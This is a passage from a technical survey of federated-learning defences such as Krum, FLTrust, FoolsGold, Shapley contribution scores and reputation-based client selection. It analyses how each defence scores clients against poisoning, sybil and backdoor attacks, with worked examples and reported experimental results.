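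Their score is a version of Zeno's that takes less computation. The server computes the gradient of its own loss once and uses it to estimate how much each update would lower that loss, instead of testing every client's model. It then subtracts the size penalty. The server drops the lower-scoring half of the updates and combines the rest with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to them. In some runs, the server also briefly trained the combined model on its 900 pictures.

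| Malicious clients | Neither | Filter only | Server training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.8% | 71.7% | 74.1% | 71.6% |
| 30% | 66.1% | 56.6% | 66.3% | 70.3% |
| 60% | 9.0% | 9.9% | 9.3% | 53.6% |

On its own, the filter made results worse when 30% of clients were malicious. Mai and colleagues explain that the geometric median already copes with a malicious minority, so the filter mostly just removes honest updates. A sample of 20 clients contains six malicious ones on average, and a filter that drops ten must then drop at least four honest ones. With plain averaging instead of the geometric median, accuracy fell to 11–12% at 30% malicious, even with the filter. A single sign-flipped update that gets past the filter can be ten times the ordinary size.

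Combining the filter with server training gave much better results, particularly when most clients were malicious. The server's data was too poor to train a good model or filter well on its own, but it could correct the model a little every round. The combination lowered accuracy by 2 points when nobody attacked and required the server to do extra training.

### Clients that test the model themselves

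A server with no suitable data can ask clients to run the test. In Power-of-Choice, a selection method, the server polls more clients than it needs, and each measures the current model's loss on its own data. The server then picks the clients with the highest losses to train. The tests use real and varied data and require almost no work from the server, but every polled client must download and run the model, even if it isn't selected.

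*Fast, Private, and Protected* (Assumpcao and Villas, 2025) also uses these reports to check the previous round. The server averages the reported losses, and if the average is more than 25% above that of the last approved model, it discards the new model, restores the old one and penalises the clients that trained in the bad round. In a test with 12 clients, the server polled nine and selected six to train in each round, while one attacker sent random noise or reversed its updates. FedAvg's accuracy collapsed, but this method reached close to 80%, as it did without an attack. In a separate run with 345 honest clients, selecting clients with high loss trained the model faster than random selection, but the server polled 32 clients to choose seven for training.

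The attacker in these tests corrupted its updates but not its loss reports. A client could corrupt both, and the threat model in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) explicitly allows a malicious client to submit any loss and any gradient. Suppose the last approved loss was 1.0 and nine clients report. If eight truthfully report 1.0 and the ninth claims 3.3, the average is 1.26, so the server discards a good round and penalises the clients that trained in it. If the ninth reports zero instead, the true loss can rise by 40% before the server rejects a round. Using the median instead of the average would stop a single client from doing either. That client could still claim a huge loss to be chosen for training, and Németh and colleagues warn more generally that malicious clients may change their behaviour or data to improve their chances of selection.

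Pavlidis, Perifanis and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Anomaly Detection for Early-Stage Diagnosis of Autism Spectrum Disorders*, add a client's total training loss to the distance between its model and the global one, and select the clients with the lowest sums. They treat a low score as a sign that a client is similar to the others, whereas Power-of-Choice treats a high loss as room for improvement. Their selection was more accurate and more stable than random choice, but the federation had only five clinicians and no attackers. Selecting for low loss gives dishonest clients a reason to report zero loss, the reverse of the incentive under Power-of-Choice. The formula also sums the loss over all of a client's records, so clients with more data tend to score worse.

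### Contribution scores and the Shapley value

Testing each model alone can miss how much a client adds to the combined model. A client whose data duplicates everyone else's may have a model that performs well but adds almost nothing. The simplest contribution score is leave-one-out: the performance of the model built from all clients minus that of the model built from all except client k.

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, averages this difference over every possible group of other clients. Let v(S) be the performance of the model built from the group S. *Fairness-Aware Federated Learning with Trajectory Shapley Value* (2026) gives accuracy and negative loss as possible choices for v. With K clients, the Shapley value of client k is

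φ_k = (1/K) · Σ [v(S with k) − v(S)] / C(K − 1, |S|)

where the sum runs over every group S that leaves out k, including the empty one, and |S| is the size of the group. An equivalent description is easier to calculate by hand: let clients join one at a time, record how much the performance changes when k joins, and average over all possible orders.

Suppose A and B have good and largely overlapping data, and C has mislabelled data. An untrained model has 10% accuracy. A or B alone reaches 70%, C alone stays at 10%, A and B together reach 76%, A or B with C reaches 64%, and all three reach 70%. The changes in percentage points are:

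| Order of joining | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | +60 | +6 | −6 |
| A, C, B | +60 | +6 | −6 |
| B, A, C | +6 | +60 | −6 |
| B, C, A | +6 | +60 | −6 |
| C, A, B | +54 | +6 | 0 |
| C, B, A | +6 | +54 | 0 |
| Average | +32 | +32 | −4 |

The three values add up to 60 points, the whole gain from 10% to 70%, which is useful for dividing a payment among the clients. Leave-one-out gives C −6 points and gives A and B only 6 each, because A and B can replace each other. If A and B held identical records, leave-one-out would score both close to zero, even though the model needs one of them.

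The exact calculation requires training a separate model for every group of clients. Ten clients form 1,024 groups, and 100 clients form about 10^30. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) gives 10! retrainings for ten clients, about 3.6 million, but that figure counts the orders in which clients can join, and those orders repeat the same 1,024 groups.

Researchers avoid retraining by combining the updates that clients have already sent. In each round, the server averages every subset of the updates, tests the results on a validation set and adds up the scores over the rounds. *Beyond Leave-One-Out* (Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with exact Shapley values for nine clients on four image datasets. The two ranked the clients almost identically, with rank correlations of 0.97 to 1.00, where 1 means the same order.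 Leave-one-out reached only 0.48 to 0.75. But for ten updates the server tests 1,024 combinations, whereas Zeno and leave-one-out each test 11 models and FedGreed tests at most 19.

GTG-Shapley cuts the number of tests further. It skips rounds in which the model barely improved, samples only some of the orders, and stops partway through an order once adding more clients changes little. These shortcuts may leave it unable to find bad clients. Pejo, Biczok and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, ran it with five clients, one of which flipped its labels. With scores rescaled to sum to 1, the attacker scored 0.192 and the honest clients 0.191 to 0.222. In another test, they randomised 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the labels on the five clients, and the client with 75% got the highest score. The differences were smaller than the variation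 between runs, so the scores gave almost no information.

Jaramillo Velez and colleagues, two of whom also worked on that study, got better results by testing every combination. With nine clients whose labels ranged from clean to entirely random, weighting updates by their Shapley scores gave a lower loss than FedAvg. The scores also identified a single label flipper more often than leave-one-out did. The two studies also used different models and numbers of clients, so the difference in shortcuts is only a likely explanation for the better results.

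Contribution scores also depend on how the server combines updates and which clients it selects. When Pejo and colleagues used Krum or Zeno to combine the updates, the label flipper sometimes scored higher than it did under plain averaging, because the rule had already removed most of the harm. *A Survey of Federated Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2023) notes that clients left out of a round get zero credit for it, so two clients with identical data can end up with different scores. Clients must also trust whoever chooses the validation set, and Pejo and colleagues showed that a client can craft its update to raise its own score or lower a rival's.

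### Backdoors

A backdoored model scores normally when tested on ordinary data. In the earlier example of the marked green cars, the poisoned model's loss is about the same as an honest one's if no validation image shows such a car. Only the size penalty in Zeno's formula could lower its score, and that might catch an attacker who enlarges the update but not one who plants the backdoor through training data alone. FedGreed would accept the update if it lowered the loss of the average, and the attacker's Shapley value would include credit for any useful data it also trained on. Polling clients has the same weakness, since honest clients do not have images of marked cars either.

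Collecting more validation data of the same kind would not help the server detect a backdoor. Measuring accuracy separately for each class would expose cruder targeted attacks, such as the relabelled dog images that Tolpegin and colleagues tested, but the server can test for a hidden mark only if it knows what the mark looks like. None of the experiments with these scores included a backdoor, and Assumpcao and Villas list it among the attacks they still have to test.

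## Scoring clients by comparing their updates

A server without good validation data can still score clients by comparing their updates. Instead of testing the updates, it assumes that honest ones share some property, such as lying close together or pointing in the same direction as an update the server trusts, and each score works only as long as its assumption holds.

### Krum: distance to the nearest neighbours

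Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues named after a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine empire, assumes that honest updates lie close together. Let n be the number of updates in a round and f the number of malicious clients the server expects among them. For each update, the server finds the n − f − 2 other updates nearest to it and adds up the squared distances:

score_i = Σ ‖Δ_i − Δ_j‖²

where the sum runs over those nearest neighbours j. A low score is good, and the server adopts the single update with the lowest score.

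Suppose six clients send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2, 1.3 and −20, and the server expects one attacker. Each client's score then depends on its 6 − 1 − 2 = 3 nearest neighbours.

| Update | Three nearest neighbours | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.9, 1.0, 1.2 | 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 | 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.11 |
| 1.0 | 0.9, 0.8, 1.2 | 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.09 |
| 1.2 | 1.3, 1.0, 0.9 | 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.14 |
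| 1.3 | 1.2, 1.0, 0.9 | 0.01 + 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.26 |
| −20 | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 | 432.64 + 436.81 + 441 = 1,310.45 |

The server adopts 1.0, close to the honest average of 1.04.

Summing the squared distances to all other updates would be simpler, but two cooperating attackers can defeat that score. Suppose the five honest clients send the same values as before, one attacker sends −23.2 and another sends −3. The average of all seven updates is then −3. The average of a set of points always has the smallest total squared distance to them, so the server would adopt −3. With f = 2, Krum counts only the three nearest neighbours, so −3 scores 45.65, while 1.0 still scores 0.09.

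Blanchard and colleagues prove that, with f attackers among n clients, Krum keeps moving the model in a useful direction if 2f + 2 < n and the honest updates are independent draws from the same distribution. The honest updates must also be fairly close to the true gradient. With ten clients, two of them attackers, the typical distance must be less than a sixth of the gradient's length. Gradients shrink as training approaches a good model, so the guarantee eventually lapses.

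### Multi-Krum

Krum discards all but one update, even when nobody attacks. Multi-Krum instead averages several updates with low scores. In the example above, averaging the five lowest-scoring updates gives 1.04, exactly the average of the honest updates.

Blanchard and colleagues proposed picking the update with the lowest score, removing it and rescoring the rest until the server has enough updates. They also mentioned scoring once and keeping the updates with the lowest scores, which takes less computation, but left open whether that was safe. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, gave the first proof that it is, for a score that counts one more neighbour. They divide the squared distance between a rule's output and the honest average by the spread of the honest updates, and take the largest value over all possible inputs.

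For 100 updates, 20 of them malicious, their formulas put Krum's worst case between 1.6 and 7.8, and Multi-Krum's between 1.3 and 4.4 if it keeps 80 updates. No rule's worst case can be below 0.33. Because the two ranges overlap, the bounds don't show which method has the better worst case, though Bareilles and colleagues cite several experiments in which Multi-Krum was more robust and trained faster.

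### When f is wrong

The server has to guess f, the number of malicious clients. If the guess is too low and Multi-Krum discards only f updates, it will always keep some malicious ones. In *The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings*, Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh added five fake clients to ten honest ones and set f to 2. The server discarded two of the 15 updates, so at least three malicious ones entered every average, and the attackers could prolong training for as long as they liked. When f exceeded the number of fake clients, the attack failed.

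Setting f, the assumed number of attackers, too high makes Multi-Krum discard honest updates and compare each update with fewer neighbours. With ten updates and f = 5, each score counts only three neighbours, so four attackers who send identical updates all get the best possible score, zero, whatever those updates contain. The condition 2f + 2 < n rules out this setting, since it limits f to 3 for ten updates.

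With 20 of 100 clients malicious and ten drawn per round, as in the earlier example, no permitted f covers the 11% of rounds that include four or more attackers. Multi-Krum can still work beyond this limit, but without its guarantee. In CIFAR-10 tests by Kritharakis and colleagues, it withstood five attackers out of ten when the clients' data was IID, but not when the data was mildly skewed.

Even when f matches the number of attackers, Krum can select a poisoned update if honest clients' updates differ widely. Suppose five honest clients send −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8, which average 0, and two attackers both send 6. With f = 2, each attacker's three nearest neighbours are the other attacker, 4 and 8, so its score is the sum of squared distances, 0 + 4 + 4 = 8. The lowest honest score is 24, so Krum selects 6.

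Fung and colleagues produced this failure with real data. Ten honest clients each held a different handwritten digit, and up to nine fake clients held 1s labelled as 7s. Even with f set to the true number of fakes, Multi-Krum removed honest clients, whose updates varied more than the fakes' updates.

### Cosine similarity

Krum's distances mix up two properties of an update, its direction and its length. Cosine similarity measures direction alone:

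cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ · ‖b‖)

The numerator multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the products, and the denominator multiplies their lengths. The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

If a model has two parameters and the reference update is (3, 4), a client that sends (4, 3) has a cosine similarity of (3 × 4 + 4 × 3)/(5 × 5) = 24/25 = 0.96. An update of (8, 6) is twice as long and also scores 0.96. An attacker that reverses the reference and multiplies it by ten, sending (−30, −40), scores −1. The score ignores length, so a server that relies on it needs another way to deal with oversized updates.

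### FLTrust: comparison with the server's own update

*FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) gives the server a small clean dataset of its own. The server trains on this data as a client would and uses the resulting update as the reference, whereas in Zeno and FedGreed the server tests clients' models on its data.

1. The server computes the cosine similarity between each client's update and its own.
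2. It replaces negative similarities with zero. The result is the client's trust score.
3. It rescales every update to the length of its own update.
4. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by trust score.

Suppose the server's update is (3, 4) and three clients send (4, 3), (0, 10) and (−30, −40). Their trust scores are 0.96, 0.8 and 0. The server shortens the second update to (0, 5), and the weighted average is about (2.2, 3.9). A plain average would be about (−8.7, −9). The method does not require a value for f, and for 100 clients the server computes 100 similarities, while Krum computes 4,950 distances.

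Cao and colleagues tested it on non-IID data with 20% of clients malicious. All clients trained in every round and took one step each, the server held 100 examples, and Krum was given the true f. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, with the data split among 100 clients. The last three rows use attacks optimised against a particular rule.

| Attack | Plain averaging | Krum | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|
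| None | 84% | 46% | 82% |
| Label flipping | 79% | 44% | 82% |
| Optimised against Krum | 76% | 10% | 82% |
| Optimised against the median and trimmed mean | 19% | 49% | 80% |
| Optimised against FLTrust | 10% | 42% | 80% |

Krum lowered accuracy by 38 points with no attacker present, a larger drop than label flipping caused with plain averaging. On handwritten digits, 10% of malicious clients were enough to make Krum's model no better than guessing. FLTrust withstood the attack designed against it until 40% to 60% of clients were malicious, depending on the dataset.

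FLTrust also stopped backdoors. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor worked on 2% of marked images, compared with all of them under plain averaging. But the attackers had multiplied their updates by 100, so the rescaling in step 3 probably explains much of this result. When Cao and colleagues left that step out on handwritten digits, the same attack raised the error rate from 5% to 94%. These results don't show how FLTrust would handle a backdoor whose update has an ordinary length.

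### When the server's own data is lopsided

FLTrust assumes that training on the server's data gives an update in roughly the right direction. Its proof also requires the server's data and every client's data to come from the same distribution, though the experiments included clients whose data did not. Cao and colleagues tested biased server datasets, drawing an increasing share of the 100 examples from one class. Wen, Ai and colleagues (2025), in *FLTG*, reran FLTrust under the same kind of bias, using handwritten digits split evenly among 100 clients, 20% of them malicious. In the table, 10% from one class means a balanced dataset.

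| Server examples from one class | Attack on Krum, 2020 | Attack on Krum, 2025 | Attack on FLTrust, 2020 | Attack on FLTrust, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | 94.6% | 96% | 94.5% |
| 40% | 93% | 94.2% | 92% | 93.7% |
| 60% | 11% | 91.0% | 88% | 9.8% |
| 80% | 11% | 93.8% | 10% | 9.8% |
| 100% | 11% | 13.3% | 10% | 9.8% |

In both studies, FLTrust is safe at 40% and has failed against one of the two attacks by 60%, but the studies differ on which attack breaks it first. Wen and colleagues' method, FLTG, keeps FLTrust's filter for negative similarities but weights the remaining clients differently. It finds the client whose update differs most from the previous global update, then gives more weight to clients that are less similar to that one. At 60%, FLTG kept 94.3% accuracy under the attack on FLTrust. It too collapsed under every attack when all the server's examples came from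 one class. Wen and colleagues rescaled the 2020 figures for Krum instead of running it, so their comparison with Krum adds no new evidence.

The 2026 attack *XFED* got past eight defences on six datasets, but a trusted server dataset helped against it. According to the same paper, such a dataset breaks the principle that the server stores no client data, but this is true only if the data comes from clients. Cao and colleagues propose that employees or hired workers create the data, as Google's staff did by typing on Gboard.

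### CosDefense: comparison with the global model

CosDefense, from *Secure Federated Learning against Model Poisoning Attacks via Client Filtering* (Yaldiz, Zhang and Avestimehr, 2023), compares the last layer of each client's update with that of the current global model, and needs neither server data nor f. The last layer turns the network's internal signals into a prediction. In an experiment with ten models trained separately on non-IID digits, this layer differed more between clients than any other, which suggests that it reflects the mix of labels a client trained on.

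An honest update should resemble the existing weights less and less as training proceeds. An attacker trying to stop the model from improving sends updates that stay aligned with those weights, so a high similarity is suspicious here. The server takes the absolute value of each similarity, rescales the round's scores to run from 0 to 1, and removes every client whose score is above the mean. The rescaling doesn't affect which clients are removed, because it moves the mean along with the scores.

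The algorithm removes every client whose score is above average, although Yaldiz and colleagues describe it as removing clients whose score is much higher than average. Suppose four honest clients score 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The mean is 0.035, so the server removes the last two. If the fourth client is instead an attacker that scores 0.90, the mean rises to 0.25 and the server removes only the attacker. If a second attacker then joins with a score of 0.20, the mean is 0.24 and the server keeps that attacker.

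The experiments used 100 clients, ten per round, with 30% malicious from round 200 onwards. The attack, inner product manipulation, tries to turn the average update against the true gradient. Accuracy after 1,000 rounds was:

| Dataset | Plain averaging | Krum | Median with clipping | CosDefense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 9.8% | 9.8% | 19.3% | 83.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10% | 10% | 21.2% | 67.6% |
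| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 10% | 20.9% | 52.0% |

Krum received the true number of attackers in every round, but in this setup about 35% of rounds include four or more attackers, which is more than Krum allows for ten updates. This probably explains part of its collapse. On the digits, Krum stayed robust when a smaller share of clients was malicious.

The evidence for CosDefense's lead comes from this one attack, which began after the model had trained for 200 rounds. The experiments don't show whether the expected pattern holds in early rounds, or whether other attacks also produce updates aligned with the global model. The paper's abstract mentions backdoors, but the experiments include no backdoor attacks.

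### FoolsGold: too much agreement

FoolsGold, Fung and colleagues' defence, targets sybils, which are fake clients under one attacker's control. In contrast to Krum, it assumes that sybils pursuing the same goal send similar updates, while honest clients with their own data send more varied ones. The server therefore lowers a client's weight if its updates are too similar to another client's.

1. The server adds up all the updates each client has sent so far. Noise makes single updates of two sybils differ, but their sums converge on the shared goal.
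2. It computes the cosine similarity between the sums of every pair of clients, emphasising the last-layer parameters that matter most for predictions.
3. It notes each client's highest similarity to any other client. If one client's highest value is lower than the other's, the server shrinks the similarity it counts against that client by the ratio of the two. Fung and colleagues call this pardoning.
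4. Each client's weight is 1 minus its highest remaining similarity, rescaled so that the best client gets 1.
5. A final function pushes weights towards the extremes. At the default setting, a weight below about 0.38 becomes 0 and one above about 0.62 becomes 1.

Suppose sybils X and Y have a similarity of 0.98. Honest client A holds data for the class under attack and has a similarity of 0.4 with both, while honest client B has 0.1 with everyone. Pardoning cuts A's similarity with the sybils to 0.4 × 0.4/0.98 = 0.16, so A's weight is 0.84. B's weight is 0.975 and each sybil's is 0.02. The last two steps raise A's and B's weights to 1 and lower the sybils' to 0.

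FoolsGold does not need a value for f, and a larger group of sybils gives it more evidence. In one test on handwritten digits, 990 sybils joined ten honest clients and tried to make the model misread one digit as another. FoolsGold stopped them, but the attack succeeded when step 5 was left out, because the 990 tiny weights added up. In another test, with five sybils and ten honest clients, the attack succeeded on fewer than 1% of the targeted images, whether the honest clients each held a single class or all held the same mix of classes. Even with IID data, the randomness of training made honest updates different enough from one another for FoolsGold to distinguish them from the sybils' updates.

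*Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) found FoolsGold much more resistant to sybils than FedAvg on CIFAR-10, but notes that the server must compare every pair of clients and store a vector for each client. In tests by Fung and colleagues, the computation took under 1.5 seconds with 50 clients. It would be far harder with millions of phones, few of which return often enough to build up a history.

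### Agreement as evidence for honesty or against it

Krum and FoolsGold can score the same updates in opposite ways. In the example where honest clients sent −8 to 8 and two attackers both sent 6, Krum adopts the attackers' update because it has such close neighbours, while FoolsGold would treat that closeness as a sign of an attack. Krum easily rejects a lone attacker that sends −20, but FoolsGold performed worst against single attackers, whose updates don't resemble anyone else's. On a dataset of network traffic, it even penalised an honest client as if it were colluding with a single attacker.

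The best score for a server depends on how an attacker would get in. If accounts are easy to create, an attacker is more likely to add many similar fake clients. In a federation of hospitals, a single compromised member is more plausible, and Krum's rule fits better as long as the hospitals' data is similar.

Fung and colleagues combined Multi-Krum (with f = 1) and FoolsGold and tested them against two simultaneous attacks, one by five sybils and one by a single client that sent a single update aimed straight at its goal. Neither defense stopped both attacks alone, but together they did. The combination still assumes that the server knows how many lone attackers to expect.

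*GShield* (2025) learns what honest updates look like instead of assuming in advance whether agreement between updates is good or bad. Over several rounds, its server groups updates by similarity and records the mean and variance of the scores in the group it considers honest. It then judges later updates against that range. The server must still identify the honest group correctly while it is learning.

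## Reputation scores that build up over rounds

Most of the scores described so far are based on a single round, which is weak evidence about a client. Suppose a filter rejects 90% of malicious updates and 25% of honest ones, and the server samples ten clients from a population that is 20% malicious. An average round has two malicious clients and eight honest ones. The filter rejects 1.8 of the malicious updates and 2.0 of the honest ones, so more than half of the clients it rejects are honest.

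Ten verdicts on the same client are much better evidence than one. On average, an honest client passes 7.5 of the ten checks and a malicious one passes one. If the server flags every client that passes fewer than five, it wrongly flags 2% of honest clients and misses 0.2% of malicious ones. This assumes that the filter's mistakes are independent from round to round. If the filter rejects an honest client every time because its data is unusual, a longer record only strengthens the wrong conclusion.

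### Moving averages

A simple way to keep history is an exponential moving average, which requires only one stored number per client. If s is the client's score in the latest round it trained in, the server updates the reputation r as follows:

r_new = γ · r_old + (1 − γ) · s

The decay γ sets how slowly the server forgets. With γ = 0.9, the latest score supplies a tenth of the reputation, and a score loses half its weight after about seven rounds. Suppose a client starts at 1, misbehaves for ten rounds and scores 0 in each, and then behaves and scores 1:

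| Rounds trained | Latest behaviour | Reputation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None yet | 1.00 |
| 5 | Bad | 0.59 |
| 10 | Bad | 0.35 |
| 13 | Good | 0.53 |
| 20 | Good | 0.77 |
| 30 | Good | 0.92 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the client falls below it after seven bad rounds and returns after three good ones. A larger γ smooths out more noise but slows both changes.

Rahmati and Rahmati (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Framework with Post-Quantum Secure Aggregation*, used this rule with γ = 0.9 and a starting value of 1. Their score is the cosine similarity between a client's update and the round's trimmed mean, halved if the update is unusually long or short. They simulated 50 organisations training a network intrusion detector, with 20 taking part in each round. From round 10, 20% of the organisations reversed their updates. The server took 15 to 20 rounds to identify the attackers.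 By round 30 the attackers' reputations were below 0.3, while those of honest clients stayed above 0.85. However, the protocol also uses secure aggregation, which gives the server only the sum of the updates. The server cannot compute each client's similarity from that sum, so it is unclear how the scoring and the secure aggregation could run together.

A moving average cannot correct a score whose meaning changes during training. *Tokenized Reward Systems for Federated Learning* (2026) found this problem with cosine similarity to the round's average update. That average includes the client's own update, so even random noise resembles it slightly, scoring about ‖Δ_k‖ / (K · ‖average‖), where Δ_k is the client's update and K is the number of clients averaged. With ten clients, noise of length 2 scores 0.1 when the average also has length 2. Honest updates shrink as the model converges, and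 when the average has length 0.4, the same noise scores 0.5. In the paper's simulation, a client that sent noise overtook the honest clients by round 16. Comparing each update with the average of the others would remove this advantage. Noise can also come from clients who aren't trying to sabotage the model. According to *A Reputation Mechanism Is All You Need* (2020), free-riders, who want the model without contributing to it, typically send random updates.

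### Client selection as a multi-armed bandit

A server can also use reputations to choose who trains next, but it then learns nothing new about the clients it leaves out. Statisticians study this problem as the multi-armed bandit, in which a gambler faces several slot machines, or arms, with unknown payouts. Each play earns money and reveals something about that machine. Always playing the machine that has paid best so far (exploitation) may miss a better one, while trying the others (exploration) uses up plays.

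Wan, Hu and colleagues (2022) applied this idea in *Shielding Federated Learning* with a method called MAB-RFL. Each client is an arm, with a reward of 1 if the server's filter accepts its update and 0 if not. For each client k, the server keeps a count B_k of accepted updates and a count M_k of rejected ones, both starting at 1. Each round has four steps.

1. For every client, the server draws a number p_k between 0 and 1 from a Beta distribution, whose mean is B_k / (B_k + M_k) and which narrows as the counts grow.
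2. It selects client k with probability p_k.
3. A filter removes groups of updates that point in nearly the same direction, as sybils' updates do. It then splits the rest into two clusters and removes the smaller one if the clusters differ enough.
4. The server adds 1 to M_k for each client it rejected and to B_k for each client it accepted.

A new client has a 50% chance of selection. Nine acceptances and one rejection raise the chance to 10/12, or 83%, and the reverse record lowers it to 17%. Wan and colleagues attribute the exploration to the wide spread of the Beta distribution when a client has a short record. But drawing p_k at random and then selecting with probability p_k gives the same chance as using B_k / (B_k + M_k) directly, so the spread doesn't affect how likely a client is to be selected. That fraction never reaches zero, so every client keeps getting chances. Even an attacker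 that the filter catches every time would train about a dozen times in 100 rounds.

To show why selection matters even when the filter works, Wan and colleagues compared two ideal cases with 50 clients, 15 of them malicious, and ten selected per round. In one, the server sampled clients at random and discarded every malicious update. In the other, it selected ten honest clients. Random sampling converged more slowly and ended about 5% less accurate, probably because it left only about seven honest updates to average per round instead of ten. Both cases assume the server knows exactly which clients are malicious, so 5% is closer to an upper limit on the gain from better selection in this setting than to the gain from MAB-RFL.

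In the full test on CIFAR-10, with 24 of 50 clients malicious, MAB-RFL reached 67.9% to 73.8% accuracy under three attacks, compared with 76.3% without an attack. Accuracy with median aggregation fell to 10% under two of the attacks and 46.4% under the third. These results combine the effects of the filter and the selection, so they don't show how much the history contributed.

### VARS-FL: rewarding recent usefulness

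MAB-RFL records whether a client's updates pass a filter, but not how much they help. *VARS-FL* (Lakas and Ferrag, 2026) rewards clients for how much they help, and assumes that all clients are honest but hold very different data. After each round, the server measures how much each client's model lowers the loss on a validation set, counting any increase as zero. It divides each reduction by the largest one in the round to get a quality score between 0 and 1. A single score is noisy because it depends on which other clients trained in that round. A client that lowers the loss by 0.05 scores 1 if no other client does better, but 0.25 if the best client lowers it by 0.2.

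The reputation is

R_k = (average of the client's last five quality scores) × log(1 + p_k)

where p_k is the number of rounds the client has trained in. A client that averages 0.6 and has trained ten times gets 0.6 × ln 11 = 1.44. One that averages 0.9 but has trained three times gets 0.9 × ln 4 = 1.25 and ranks lower. Many bandit methods give a bonus to arms with few trials, whereas this formula favours familiar clients.

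The server explores in two other ways. It selects clients at random for the first 15 rounds, and after that it gives 70% of places to the clients with the highest reputations and 30% to others chosen at random. If ten of 100 clients train per round, about 21 will not have trained when the random phase ends. Their reputation is zero, and each has only about a 3% chance per round of getting one of the three random places.

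Lakas and Ferrag trained a classifier of 15 types of network traffic for 100 rounds in this setting, with three different random seeds:

| Selection | Average final accuracy | Rounds to reach 80%, by run |
|---|---|---|
| Random (FedAvg) | 76.7% | 99, never, never |
| Oort | 68.7% | never, never, never |
| Power-of-Choice | 79.3% | 99, 93, 67 |
| VARS-FL | 81.9% | 63, 60, 58 |

The server's validation set had 110,407 examples from the same source as the clients' data, but a balanced set of 2,250 gave nearly the same accuracy, 81.6%. In one run, the method's recall on one type of network attack was 78.7%, compared with 89.7% for random selection. Lakas and Ferrag explain that the model already recognised this attack well, so clients with examples of it barely lowered the loss and earned low reputations.

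### Reputation without test data

*Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* (Bouchiha and Blanc, 2026) presents R2CFL, a method for open projects that anyone can join. R2CFL bases a client's reputation on whether a robust filter accepts the client, so the server needs no validation set.

1. The server averages each update with its nearest neighbours. After a warm-up period, neighbours with a high reputation count for more.
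2. Multi-Krum selects a fixed number of the resulting updates, 13 out of 20 in the main experiments.
3. Each accepted client gets 1 and each rejected client 0. The server blends this with a softer score, which is higher for clients whose updates lie closer to the others.
4. The blended score enters a moving average that starts at 0.5, with a base decay of 0.95.

R2CFL's reputation score measures how often a client agrees with the majority, whereas VARS-FL measures how much a client improves the model. A client with rare but valuable data could therefore score well in VARS-FL and badly in R2CFL. Backdoor attacks are a reason to prefer measuring agreement, because a backdoored model can perform normally on validation data. In one backdoor test on non-IID CIFAR-10, with six of 20 clients malicious, R2CFL's filter caught 98% of malicious updates, compared with 53% for a method that ranks clients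 by validation performance.

The evidence for the reputations themselves is weaker. Bouchiha and Blanc simulated them by randomly accepting or rejecting each client according to the filter's measured error rates. In the same setting, honest clients ended with reputations of about 0.81 and attackers with 0.08. The simulation gives every honest client the same chance of rejection, so it can't show whether the filter keeps rejecting the same ones. The filter also had nearly identical error rates without reputation.

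### Trust earned early and abused later

An attacker can behave honestly until the server trusts it and then send bad updates. *Reliable Federated Learning for Mobile Networks* (2019) tested a worker that performed well in six training tasks to raise its reputation, then used poisoned data with probability 0.8. Waiting may even help an attacker, since Tolpegin and colleagues found that label flipping works best when many malicious clients take part in late rounds. By then, those clients also have their longest records.

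A client's score responds faster to changes in its behavior when older results count for less. MAB-RFL keeps every past result at full weight, so 60 good rounds protect a client through many bad ones. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (Jia, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system without a central server, multiplies the counts of good and bad results by 0.95 before adding each new result, so older results gradually lose weight.

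In *A Four-Pronged Defense Against Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (Wan, Lu and colleagues, 2023), the server keeps two records of how often each client's updates are accepted, one over the client's lifetime and one over the last ten rounds in which it trained. The server uses whichever record has the lower share of accepted updates, so a client has a low chance of selection if either record is poor, even when the other is good.

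The table applies these rules to two clients. The filter accepts the first client's updates 60 times and then rejects them, and does the opposite to the second client.

| Rule | First client after 10 rejections | Rejections until the first client is below 0.5 | Second client after 10 acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime counts (MAB-RFL) | 0.85 | 61 | 0.15 |
| Fading counts, 0.95 (OpenCLAW-Nexus) | 0.59 | 14 | 0.41 |
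| Moving average, 0.9 | 0.35 | 7 | 0.65 |
| Lower of lifetime and last ten (four-pronged defence) | 0.08 | 6 | 0.15 |

The four-pronged defence is the fastest to lower a client's score when a previously reliable client starts sending bad updates, and it restores the score as slowly as lifetime counts do. It is therefore also the harshest on an honest client whose updates the filter wrongly flags several times in a row.

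The experiments provide little evidence of how much this rule helps. The defence also has two filters and a step that repairs slightly corrupted updates. Removing only the selection rule lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.6 to 3.4 points when 30% of clients were malicious, so the other parts provided most of the protection. The rule was designed for attackers that behave well at first, but the paper doesn't describe any test of that case.

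In Rahmati and Rahmati's simulation, some attackers sent honest updates around rounds 40 to 50 and partly regained their reputations. Rahmati and Rahmati credit the decay factor of 0.9 with preventing a fast recovery. But by the formula, a client at 0.3 that scored 1 in ten rounds of training would rise to 0.76. The attackers probably recovered slowly mainly because the server seldom selected them.

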